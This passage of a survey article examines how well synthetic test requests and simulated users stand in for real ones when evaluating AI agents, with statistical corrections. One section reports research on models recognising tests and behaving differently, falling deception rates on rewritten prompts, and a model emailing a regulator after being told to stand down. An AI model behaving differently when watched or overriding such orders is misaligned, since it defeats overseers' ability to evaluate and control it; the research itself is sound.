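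GPT-4o's score rose by about as much as the other agents' scores did, by 26 points on airline tasks against an average of 24 for the others, and by 17 on retail tasks against 12. This suggests little self-bias, which was a concern because GPT-4o also wrote the tasks, played the customer and judged the conversations.

The high correlations may mostly reflect the models' general strength. In the table, IntellAgent's retail scores have a correlation of 0.95 with τ-bench's *airline* scores, slightly higher than the 0.92 with its retail scores. Six models are too few to interpret the difference, but the 0.92 correlation is not evidence that the generated retail requests capture something specific to retail.

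The two tests could also share an error. IntellAgent uses τ-bench's policies, tools and database structure, and in both tests a language model plays the customer. Trials with people have found simulated customers more polite than human ones. If this politeness helps one agent more than another, it could do so in both tests, and their results would still agree. IntellAgent's simulated customer is also told how the agent is supposed to behave, and can end the conversation when the agent breaks a policy.

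Where IntellAgent and τ-bench differ, τ-bench may be wrong, even though it is older. All the models had trouble with IntellAgent's policies on getting the user's consent. τ-bench can't detect this fault, because its score doesn't depend on how the agent reaches the end state.

IntellAgent's descriptions of correct behaviour can be wrong as well. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) ran IntellAgent with five generators and had language models rate the resulting tests. Stronger generators nearly always produced higher-rated tests. The team found that some descriptions in the low-rated airline tasks left out a required confirmation, gave the wrong compensation or included forbidden actions, so an agent that followed the policy could fail those tasks.

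However, a low rating can reflect a task's format as well as its quality. The judges rated τ³-bench's hand-made airline tasks about as low as the tests from the two weakest generators, Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. Koren and colleagues attribute this partly to τ³-bench's format, which specifies only the final outcome.

### Tasks built from tool sequences

Most benchmark developers write a scenario first and then work out which tools the agent needs. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order to cover more combinations of tools. Its method, TASTE, starts with a sequence of tool calls, such as looking up a customer, finding a flight and changing a reservation.

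A simple statistical model picks each tool on the basis of the previous two. Leaving out a smoothing term and a temperature setting, the rule is

P(t) ∝ S⁺(t) / S⁻(t)

where S⁺(t) is how often tool t followed those two tools in plausible sequences, and S⁻(t) is how often it did so in implausible ones. Suppose one tool has values of 40% and 10%, and another has 10% and 40%. Their ratios are 4 and 0.25, so the model picks the first tool 16 times as often. A language model judges whether each new sequence is plausible, and the counts change accordingly. Sequences that modify a reservation after cancelling it, for example, soon become rare. In the airline domain, 86.7% of the trained model's sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% of random ones.

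TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences per domain and clusters them by the total weight of the edits that turn one sequence into another. Adding or removing a tool has a weight of 1, while exchanging one kind of flight search for another has a weight of 0.33. TASTE keeps the most central plausible sequence from each cluster, which gives 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, the same numbers as in τ²-bench.

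Gemini 3 Flash generates a customer and database records to fit each sequence. To check that the task is solvable, a verifier agent attempts it with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details missing. Gemini 3 Pro then makes the task harder without changing the correct calls. In the easy version of one task, Liam Cohen gives his reservation numbers and asks for $50 in compensation for a delay. In the harder version, he tells the agent to find the reservations itself, insists on a credit card that isn't in his profile and demands $150.

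The team tested 11 pairs of agent and simulated user on these tasks and on a corrected version of τ²-bench. They emphasise that Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61. But the 0.28 is the chance of succeeding three times in a row, while the original range covers single attempts and leaves out a score of 0.72. The scores for single attempts are:

| Domain | Simulated user | τ²-bench, corrected | TASTE |
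|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The fall is still large, at 26 to 44 points.

### Harder tasks or faulty ones?

Faulty tasks would lower the scores just as hard ones do. To test how well the verifier catches faulty tasks, Keren and colleagues ran it on 136 original τ²-bench tasks, 17 of which later needed substantial corrections. The published results imply that the verifier passed about two of those 17 and rejected about a fifth of the valid tasks.

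The share of faulty tasks after the check depends on the share before it. If 17% of the tasks from TASTE's generator were faulty, the same share that needed correction in *τ-Emotion-Bench*, about 3% would be faulty after the check. Even if half were faulty before the check, only about 13% would be faulty after it. The verifier may be worse at catching a generator's mistakes than people's, but faulty tasks are unlikely to explain most of a fall of 26 points or more.

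The team also examined the 15 tasks that no pair solved and found all of them valid. Each of the other 263 was solved by at least one pair, so their expected end states must be reachable. A few of these could still be ambiguous, since an agent can solve an ambiguous task by guessing correctly.

Most of the fall in success rates seems to come from the deliberate hardening. In the airline and retail domains, hardening lowered two agents' success rates by 36% to 55%, about as much as Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from τ²-bench to TASTE. The tasks in TASTE are also longer. Its airline tasks require an average of 11.4 tool calls, compared with 2.8 in τ²-bench.

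The older benchmark may also have been too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose correct solution makes no change to the database. On these tasks, the scoring program can't distinguish an agent that handles the conversation correctly from one that does nothing.

TASTE probably measures real weaknesses in handling long and awkward requests, but its customers aren't a sample of real ones. In the easy version of one retail task, a customer named Alice Vance asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time because she accidentally closed it. The generator apparently had to invent a reason for each time the category-listing tool appeared in the sequence.

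The new tasks also changed the ranking. Of 75 pairs of agents compared in the same domain with the same simulated user, 14 switched places. On retail tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth to second while Gemini 3 Flash fell from second to fourth. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because no human customers tried either set of tasks.

In a smaller experiment, the team adapted TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps. On 24 of AppWorld's own tasks, four agents scored between 42% and 88%. On 50 easy synthetic tasks, all four scored 84% or 86%. The easy tasks hardly distinguished between the agents, which shows why the team also made harder versions. Hardening lowered the scores to between 50% and 60%.

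### Validity, fidelity and diversity

SynAE, a framework by Wang and colleagues, compares a synthetic test with real data on three properties. *Validity* is the share of tasks whose reference tool calls or answers accomplish what the user asked for. *Fidelity* is how closely the synthetic data resembles the real data in wording, tool use, outputs and agent performance. *Diversity* is how varied the tasks are, whether or not they resemble real ones.

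Two of the fidelity measures correspond to the difference between a wrong score and a wrong ranking. *Task difficulty difference* is the average gap in success rates:

TDD = (1/h) Σ |rⱼ − sⱼ|

Here h is the number of agents, and rⱼ and sⱼ are agent j's success rates on the real and synthetic tasks. *Ranking divergence* is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, so a higher value is better, despite its name.

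The "real" data came from existing benchmarks. One was T1, with 225 conversations about tourist attractions. NVIDIA NeMo, a commercial tool for generating data, wrote two synthetic versions using the small model Nemotron, with less and more randomness:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Average gap | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100% | 64% | 96% | | |
| Nemotron, less random | 100% | 56% | 64% | 13 points | 1.0 |
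| Nemotron, more random | 100% | 32% | 30% | 33 points | 0.5 |

The first synthetic version ranks the agents in the same order as the established benchmark, but its score for agent 3 is 32 points too low. Agent 3's lead over agent 2 shrinks from 32 points to 8, and in the second version agent 3 falls slightly behind.

Wang and colleagues also deliberately degraded the T1 conversations by masking between 10% and 90% of the words and having a language model fill the gaps. As they masked more words, the tool-use patterns generally moved further from the original ones. Even so, the three agents ranked in the same order at four of the five masking levels, which they attribute to the more capable models still doing better.

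This is weak evidence that bad requests leave rankings intact. The agents run on models with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which should be easy to rank because they differ so much in size. Three agents also have only six possible orders, so a random order would be perfect one time in six and have a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also wrote the reference answers for the masked requests before being tested as one of the agents, which could have helped it keep its rank. The correlation was lower on the other two benchmarks. It was 0.5 at every masking level on BFCL, a test of tool calls, and either 0.5 or 0 on ACP, a set of planning questions.

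A case study shows how a developer might use the three properties. The team removed most of the T1 conversations about four kinds of attraction, such as sport and food, and then tried to fill the gap.

| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 with most of the four kinds removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Keywords replaced in existing requests | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
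| NeMo with Nemotron 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Replacing keywords produced conversations in which a user asked about sport and the assistant offered museums or concerts. The generated data avoided this mismatch, but only GPT-4o mini also kept fidelity high. The shop could use the same method to check whether generated Portuguese complaints resemble the real ones it receives, but it would need more than one real complaint.

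The fidelity scores must be measured against the reduced data, because that data gets a perfect 1.00. A generator that perfectly restored the missing attractions would therefore score below 1.00. Each figure in the table is also an average of several measures on different scales, so 0.94 doesn't mean that agents' scores would be 94% accurate.

### Synthetic versions of human-written tests

Benchmarks with human-written questions are a better comparison because they don't share the synthetic test's generator or simulated user. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two such benchmarks. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation in a text, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities.

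Getting valid questions took several rounds of rewriting the prompts and adding filters. In the end, one of the researchers judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen other language researchers, who didn't know which questions were synthetic, rated the generated ones valid slightly more often than the human-written ones. The team then tested five models on valid questions:

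| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, synthetic | DROP, human | DROP, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The synthetic DROP questions raised scores by an average of 21 points but kept all five models in the same order. Synthetic CondaQA raised scores by only 7 points, yet GPT-4o went from last place to first and six of the ten pairs of models switched order. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

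The DROP results are more encouraging. The CondaQA scores were close together, so chance may explain some of the reversals. Another possible cause is self-bias within a model family, since the models that gained the most on CondaQA, GPT-4o and o3-mini, come from the same company as the generator, GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 Turbo itself gained only 3 points.

The researchers suggest that people write in more varied and creative ways. Human-written CondaQA questions were longer, and their writers sometimes interpreted the instructions loosely. Reviewers may count this as a fault, although it makes a test harder. The prompts that kept GPT-4 Turbo to the instructions may also have made its questions simpler. The team also dropped generated questions on which human annotators couldn't agree, which probably contributed too.

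### Questions grounded in documents

A generator can also write questions from a document that contains the answers. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) tests this on 12 datasets that pair passages with human-written questions. The method splits a document into sections. A language model lists the topics in each section, then writes a question, an answer and a justification for every topic.

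They compared the scores of 13 models on the human and synthetic questions. These are the results for multiple-choice questions with some of the generators:

| Generator | Spearman correlation of rankings | Pearson correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Five generators combined | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.54 |

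Combining generators worked well, as it did in *SILENCER*, but only for multiple-choice questions. With open-ended questions, the combined test's rank correlation fell to 0.61. The choice of generator also matters a lot, and a capable model isn't always a good generator. GPT-4.1 mini's questions were so easy that all the models scored close to 100%.

Question length is probably why the synthetic tests overstate the models' scores, since tests with longer questions tended to overstate them more. Generators add detail so that a question makes sense without the passage, and the detail can help a model find the answer. One question about the Fortress of Louisbourg repeats nearly a whole sentence from its passage and leaves out only the year. Search queries that contain terms from the answer cause a similar problem.

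The design of the comparison may partly explain why Llama 4 Maverick came first. Many of the human questions depended on their passage and had no answer options, so Maverick reworded them and wrote the incorrect options. This could have made the human test more like Maverick's own. Majurski and Matuszek report almost the same results when two other models did the rewording, which is evidence against a large effect. With open-ended questions, which need no incorrect options, a different generator came first.

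They also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. The rank correlation with the original was 0.83, although the question topics didn't match. They checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found nine faulty. One was about how "the text" describes the protective film on the Statue of Liberty, but the models being tested weren't given the text.

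## Evidence from real usage and from practitioners

A company with usage logs can compare generated requests with what its users actually asked. Hong, Troynikov and colleagues did this in *Generative Benchmarking*, using questions to WandBot, the technical support bot of Weights & Biases, a platform for building AI applications. Three of the four authors are from Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has an interest in the result, and the fourth works at Weights & Biases.

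### A support bot's logged questions

The log contained 2,003 different questions. The team sorted them into clusters with an embedding model and labelled 693 by hand. These were five typical questions from each of 72 clusters, and 333 others. For each question, they looked through the documents that four embedding models retrieved, and searched the documentation themselves if none was relevant. They found a matching document for 560 questions. They weighted each question in proportion to the size of its cluster, so the test had roughly the same mix of common subjects as the log. Questions that fitted no cluster got a weight of only 0.1, so unusual requests hardly affected the scores.

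Claude 3.5 Sonnet first filtered 13,319 documents down to the 8,490 that users seemed likely to ask about, dropping items such as news of a start-up's funding. It then wrote one question for each remaining document. A description of the bot's purpose and some examples of past user questions steered it towards questions like those real users ask.

The table compares the four embedding models on both sets. Recall@10 is the share of questions for which the matching document is among the first ten results.

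| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, generated | NDCG@10, real | NDCG@10, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 67.0% | 67.9% | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 55.2% | 60.2% | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 51.1% | 53.2% | 0.341 | 0.389 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 43.9% | 53.0% | 0.282 | 0.397 |

By recall, the models rank in the same order on the generated questions as on the real ones, but the third model's lead over the fourth shrinks from 7.2 points to 0.2. By NDCG, the two change places. Hong and colleagues play this down because the scores are close, but they are close only on the generated questions. On the real ones, the third model led by 0.059 NDCG, more than the gap between first and second place. A buyer would want to know about that difference, and the generated questions didn't show it.

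The team also generated questions without the description and examples. These questions ranked the models similarly but overstated their scores more. Steering therefore made the absolute scores more accurate, but there's little sign that it was needed for the ranking, at least with only four models.

A company choosing between Jina's embedding model and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large would have been better off testing them with synthetic questions about its own documents than relying on public benchmark scores. Jina's model beats text-embedding-3-large on all the English tasks of MTEB, a standard test of embedding models, but it did worse on WandBot's questions, both real and generated.

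However, the comparison leaves out the 133 of the 693 labelled questions that had no matching document, so, like the synthetic test of the Warsaw university chatbot, it doesn't measure performance on such questions.

One advantage of private logs over public data as a standard of comparison is that a model is less likely to have memorised them. When Claude wrote questions for passages from a public Wikipedia benchmark, about 12% were the same or nearly the same as the benchmark's own, including a 19-word question about a rifle. Hong and colleagues think Claude had memorised the benchmark's questions. Some short passages may have only one obvious question, but that is a less likely explanation for a 19-word match. A generator that repeats a benchmark's questions will also reproduce its ranking, which makes synthetic questions look more reliable than they are.

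Logs can also supply test tasks. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *DRACO* from requests that people had sent to Perplexity's research agent. They removed personal details, then filtered and expanded the requests into complex tasks that a judge can score objectively. This keeps the test closer to real needs than generating requests from a list of topics would. But the filter removes simple and hard-to-score requests, so a *DRACO* score doesn't estimate how often the agent satisfies its users.

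### Simulated users compared with chat logs

WandBot's questions are single requests. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examines whole conversations. It uses 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. A language model had already summarised what each user wanted, and 24 simulators each used these summaries to pursue the same goals in new conversations.

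The team wanted to know whether the simulators reproduce the whole range of human behaviour, not just whether a typical message sounds human. Their method has three steps.

1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background, responded to the assistant and expressed themselves.
2. An embedding model turns the descriptions into vectors, and an algorithm sorts them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
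3. The team compares the share of real conversations in each cluster, P(c), with the share of simulated ones, Q(c).

The main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c) / M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c) / M(c))

where M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c). With natural logarithms, it is 0 when the shares are identical and about 0.69 when real and simulated users have no cluster in common. Suppose there were only two clusters, terse users and chatty ones. If 80% of real users but only 20% of simulated users were terse, the divergence would be 0.19.

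For a baseline, the team compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

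Two random samples of 5,000 conversations from the same population would differ by about 0.025 through chance alone, so the baseline is about as low as it could be. The simulators' gaps are many times larger. A simple classifier could also distinguish real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator.

Mehri and colleagues propose reducing the gap by combining two simulators, picking one at random for each conversation. This works best when the two behave differently from each other, but the reduction is small. The best combinations in the table lower the smallest gap from 0.246 to 0.226 in coding and from 0.411 to 0.401 in writing, which is still about eight times the baseline in coding and about 20 times in writing. UserLM-8B's results may also be too good, because its developers trained it on WildChat.

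In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It mostly missed those who write tersely and give orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely show. Trials with recruited users found similar differences. Across the simulators, the gap between simulated and real users was relatively small in how they make requests and give background, and larger in style and in what they do from turn to turn. A test that needs only an opening request may therefore be less affected than one that needs a whole conversation.

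Some of the gap may come from the assistant, because the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People complain and correct less when the answers are good, and the baseline doesn't reveal this effect because both groups of real users had talked to the same assistant. The size of the gap also depends on what the team compared. When they embedded the raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, every simulator looked close to real users. They argue that raw text mostly reflects the subject of a conversation, which the simulator gets from the summary. That's plausible, and people shown three descriptions picked the one from a different cluster 87% of the time. Still, the figures are better for comparing simulators than for judging how wrong an agent's score will be, which the study didn't measure.

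### Requests that look like tests

Language models can also often tell simulated conversations from real ones. This matters most in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies or breaks rules, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would with real users. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, studied Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). Petri is a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the software tools for the model being tested. The team showed the tested model a Petri transcript beside a real WildChat conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet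 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

These figures probably exaggerate how often a model recognises a test unprompted, since choosing between two transcripts when asked is easier. There were only 20 real conversations, and the subject alone may reveal the test, because Petri's scenarios, unlike most everyday chats, tempt the model to misbehave. Rewriting each simulated message after the tested model had criticised it raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 10% to 26%. In coding tests, running the model inside the software of a real product such as Claude Code raised the figure from 9% to 21%.

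When the scenarios were rewritten to be more realistic, a judge also found more worrying behaviour in three of the models and less in GPT-5.5, so realism can affect how models compare as well as their scores. But the rewriting also changed the situations the models faced. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to contact. The realistic versions never put it in that position, so its improvement doesn't necessarily mean that it had been reacting to a test.

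Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, ran into the same difficulty with 371 role-playing prompts. They used a classifier that estimates how test-like a prompt is from a model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), an earlier study with this kind of classifier, had found that between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests looked like tests. Xiong and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions of each prompt and kept the one that looked least like a test. Across six models, the share of deceptive answers fell by an average of about 25 percentage points. They attribute this to the models no longer recognising a test, but the rewriting may also have changed the task. In their example, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a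 colleague named Emily, while in the new version a user asks for advice on how to damage Emily's reputation. Refusing to help that user is different from refusing to lie in a role-play. The classifier also still rated about 74% of the rewritten prompts as test-like.

### When a machine sends the request

In some systems, a language model writes the real requests. When a customer tells the household-goods shop's agent that her kettle came with a cracked lid, the agent might send the help pages' search engine the query "refund damaged item" instead of the customer's own words.

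Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages contained more than 20 terms, while almost all the web queries the agents wrote from them had fewer than 10 to 15. People typing into a search engine usually enter two to four terms. The agents also tended to send several queries per message, with a median of two for Claude and four for Grok.

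In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave questions from three public collections to three small search agents and recorded every query the agents sent. About 5% of those queries had spelling mistakes, compared with 16% of the original questions, and words such as "what" and "how" were 25% to 50% less common. The agents' queries also repeated words more often, though some repetition is inevitable when an agent writes several queries about one question. Pezzuti and colleagues point out that researchers often write synthetic queries to resemble human ones, so those queries don't represent agents either.

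If a search engine serves agents, a model-written query can be a real request rather than a substitute for one. The shop could feed its 30 logged messages to its agent, collect the queries the agent sends, and test the help-page search on those. Correcting the queries' spelling or making them sound more human would make the test less realistic.

The queries used to test a search engine have to come from the agent that will use it. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 user messages to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Giving one OpenAI model the search instructions of another changed how often it searched, but differences between the models remained. In Pezzuti and colleagues' experiment, an agent with 3 billion parameters ran 296 searches for 7,405 questions, while one with 7 billion ran about 18,400. An engine that does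 well on one agent's queries may therefore receive very different queries from another agent.

The agents also need realistic messages to start from. Pezzuti and colleagues took theirs from benchmarks, so their collection can't show which subjects agents search for most. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research, between June and December 2025. In a sample of a million, fewer than 0.4% closely resembled a question from any of four well-known benchmarks. This is weak evidence for the varied, open-ended use that Ning and colleagues infer from it, because an agent usually rewrites a benchmark question before searching, and there are many other benchmarks. The requests also came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of about 26,000 each, so much of this traffic may be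 automated experiments.

Even a perfect log of agents' queries is a limited test of a different search engine. On average, 54% of the new words in an agent's later queries had appeared in documents it had already retrieved. This doesn't prove that the agent took the words from those documents, but a different search engine would have returned different documents, and the agent would probably have written different queries next. A fixed list of logged queries is therefore fairest for the first query of each session. To compare two search engines properly, an evaluator should run the agent with each.

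Most agents serve people, and for those agents a model-written request is still only a substitute for one written by a person. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 92.5% of deployed agents mainly served people, and only about 8% served other software.

### What practitioners accept

Practitioners differ on when synthetic data is a good enough substitute. In *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) interviewed five people at IBM before adding a data generator to EvalAssist, a tool for refining the criteria that language-model judges apply.

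| Role | Use of synthetic data |
|---|---|
| Data scientist | For training, not for evaluation |
| Research scientist | Not for final evaluation, but for intermediate work such as retrieval, paraphrasing and adding to scarce data |
| Senior technical architect | Avoids it for evaluation and prefers real inputs, especially for products that end users see |
| Distinguished engineer | As a last resort, after real or lightly modified examples |
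| AI engineer | Often, for example to turn 10 of a client's question-and-answer pairs into 30 |

Only the AI engineer readily uses synthetic data for this purpose, but still starts from real examples. The research scientist worried that using a model's output for both training and evaluation would inflate scores. The distinguished engineer called synthetic data a "copy of a copy", because each round of generation may add errors or amplify bias, especially in subjects with little data. The experiments on self-bias and on languages such as Bemba give some support to both concerns.

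Many of the interviewees also doubted that a model could write good ambiguous or borderline cases, yet they wanted a tool that could. They asked for control over length, tone and persona, and for batches of three to five examples that they could check before generating more. Five people at one company can't show how common these views are, and they gave opinions in interviews that didn't test whether synthetic data had misled anyone.

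Four of the five teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* that had built their own benchmark also drew on real material, such as existing test cases, logs and support tickets. The fifth wrote its benchmark from scratch with experts' labels. Among the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate deployed agents, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge, often together with human checks.

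Teams in quite different fields use a similar routine. They start with a small set of questions and trusted answers, collect interactions once people use the agent, and have experts review new cases before adding them to the set. The household-goods shop could do the same after launch. Even a few dozen reviewed messages a month would soon give it real, labelled requests to compare with its 500 synthetic ones.

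## Correcting synthetic scores with a few real labels

A few dozen real messages with known correct responses can't replace the household-goods shop's 500 synthetic ones, but they can show roughly how wrong the synthetic scores are. If an agent's true success rate is p, the 95% margin of error with n labelled requests is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 points with 50 requests and 6 points with 200. A sample of 50 would probably reveal a synthetic score that is 20 points too high, but not one that is 5 points too high.

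### Restoring the real mix with unlabelled logs

To find out how common each scenario is, the shop only needs to know what each logged message is about, not the right response to it. It can then multiply the agent's success rate on synthetic requests in each scenario by that scenario's share of the logged messages, and add up the results.

Estimating the shares accurately takes a fairly large log. If a fifth of all messages are complaints in Portuguese, a sample of 30 messages estimates that share with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and a sample of 1,500 with a margin of 2. In the example of agents X and Y, moving 5 points of weight from Portuguese complaints to refunds would put the worse agent ahead. The shares also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that models tend to perform worse after deployment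 when users' prompts move away from the models' training data.

Reweighting corrects only the mix error. It assumes that the synthetic requests within each scenario are as hard as real ones. The shop can test this assumption with labelled messages from one scenario, but only roughly. With 30 real Portuguese complaints and a success rate of 30%, the margin of error is 16 points.

Narrower scenarios make the assumption more plausible. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) narrows them as far as possible, giving each prompt its own weight to predict a model's score on a new programming benchmark from an existing one. In principle, the weight is the prompt's probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. But weighting can't add kinds of requests that the generator never writes.

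### Prediction-powered inference

Logged messages without labels can also make the score itself more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), adapting an old technique from survey sampling. Suppose the agent handles N unlabelled and n labelled real messages, and a judge gives each result a score f. For the labelled messages, the shop also knows y, which is 1 if the result matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

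(mean of f over the N messages) + (mean of y − f over the n messages)

The second part measures the judge's average error and removes it from the first. If E is an average over all real messages, the first part has an expected value of E[f] and the second has an expected value of E[y] − E[f]. They add up to E[y], the agent's true success rate, however biased the judge is. This requires both sets of messages to be random samples from the same population.

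A poor judge costs precision instead. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(Var(y − f) / n + Var(f) / N)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 unlabelled results. On 200 labelled ones it passes 79%, but only 70% are correct, so its pass rate is 9 points too high and the corrected score is 71%. If the judge is wrong about 15% of individual results, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the labels alone, which is the precision you would get from about 270 labels without the judge. With a judge that is wrong only 5% of the time, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 600 labels. With one that is wrong 27% of the time, the margin would be 7.3 points, which is worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a factor that shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

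In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labelled images with the method and 449 without it. The reduction was smaller for a question about gene expression, which took 764 labels instead of 900. In every application they tried, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the right answer.

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to model evaluation in *AutoEval Done Right* (2024). They used 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Adding the judge's votes made each human vote worth 20% to 25% more, so an evaluator could collect about a fifth fewer human votes. The "synthetic data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the judge's votes, since people wrote the prompts.

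Removing bias doesn't make a tiny difference detectable. In a simulation in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), the true difference between two candidates was 0.0004, and an automatic score favoured the wrong one. Correcting the score with labels restored the right order on average over 2,000 repetitions. But the strictest intervals couldn't establish an improvement in any repetition, even with 2,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled prompts.

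### When the requests themselves are synthetic

Now suppose the shop has no unlabelled messages and uses its synthetic ones as the N requests. The first part of the estimate then has an expected value of E_syn[f], the judge's average score on synthetic requests, and the whole estimate comes to

E_real[y] + (E_syn[f] − E_real[f])

The part in brackets is a bias, equal to the mean of f on synthetic requests minus its mean on real ones. If the judge passes 88% of results on synthetic requests and 80% on real ones, the shop gets 79% instead of 71%, and the margin of error doesn't include this bias. A perfect judge doesn't remove the bias, because y − f is then always zero and the "corrected" score is the synthetic score. When the shop compares two agents, the bias cancels only if it is the same for both.

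The shop could try to estimate the bias from its n labelled messages and subtract it:

(synthetic mean of f) + (real mean of y − f) − (synthetic mean of f − real mean of f) = real mean of y

The synthetic terms all cancel, leaving the shop with only its n labels. Synthetic requests can therefore improve the estimate only if the evaluator adds other information or accepts more risk. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that the available corrections mostly suit real records with missing values, not fully synthetic ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction that can still work when the test requests differ from the labelled ones, given an assumption about the judge. But it corrects only the judge's errors, so applying it to synthetic requests would give the agent's correct score on those requests, not on real ones.

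Byun, Gupta and colleagues add information by generating each synthetic text from one particular real text, in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025). For a simple average, their approach amounts to

(mean of y over labelled requests) + λ × (mean of g over all synthetic versions − mean of g over the versions of labelled requests)

where g is the score on the synthetic version of a request and λ is a weight estimated from the data. Both means of g come from versions of randomly chosen real requests, so the difference between them averages zero even if the versions are terrible. If an agent tends to fail on a synthetic version when it fails on the original, the extra term cancels some of the luck in which requests got labels.

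Byun and colleagues tested this on eight regression problems, such as how expressions of uncertainty affect the perceived politeness of online requests. The method had the lowest error on all eight, and when labels were few it cut the mean squared error by more than half. Adding synthetic texts to an adapted version of *PPI++* brought no gain on five of the eight. None of the problems involved agents. The method also needs plenty of unlabelled real texts, so it wouldn't help a shop with 30 messages.

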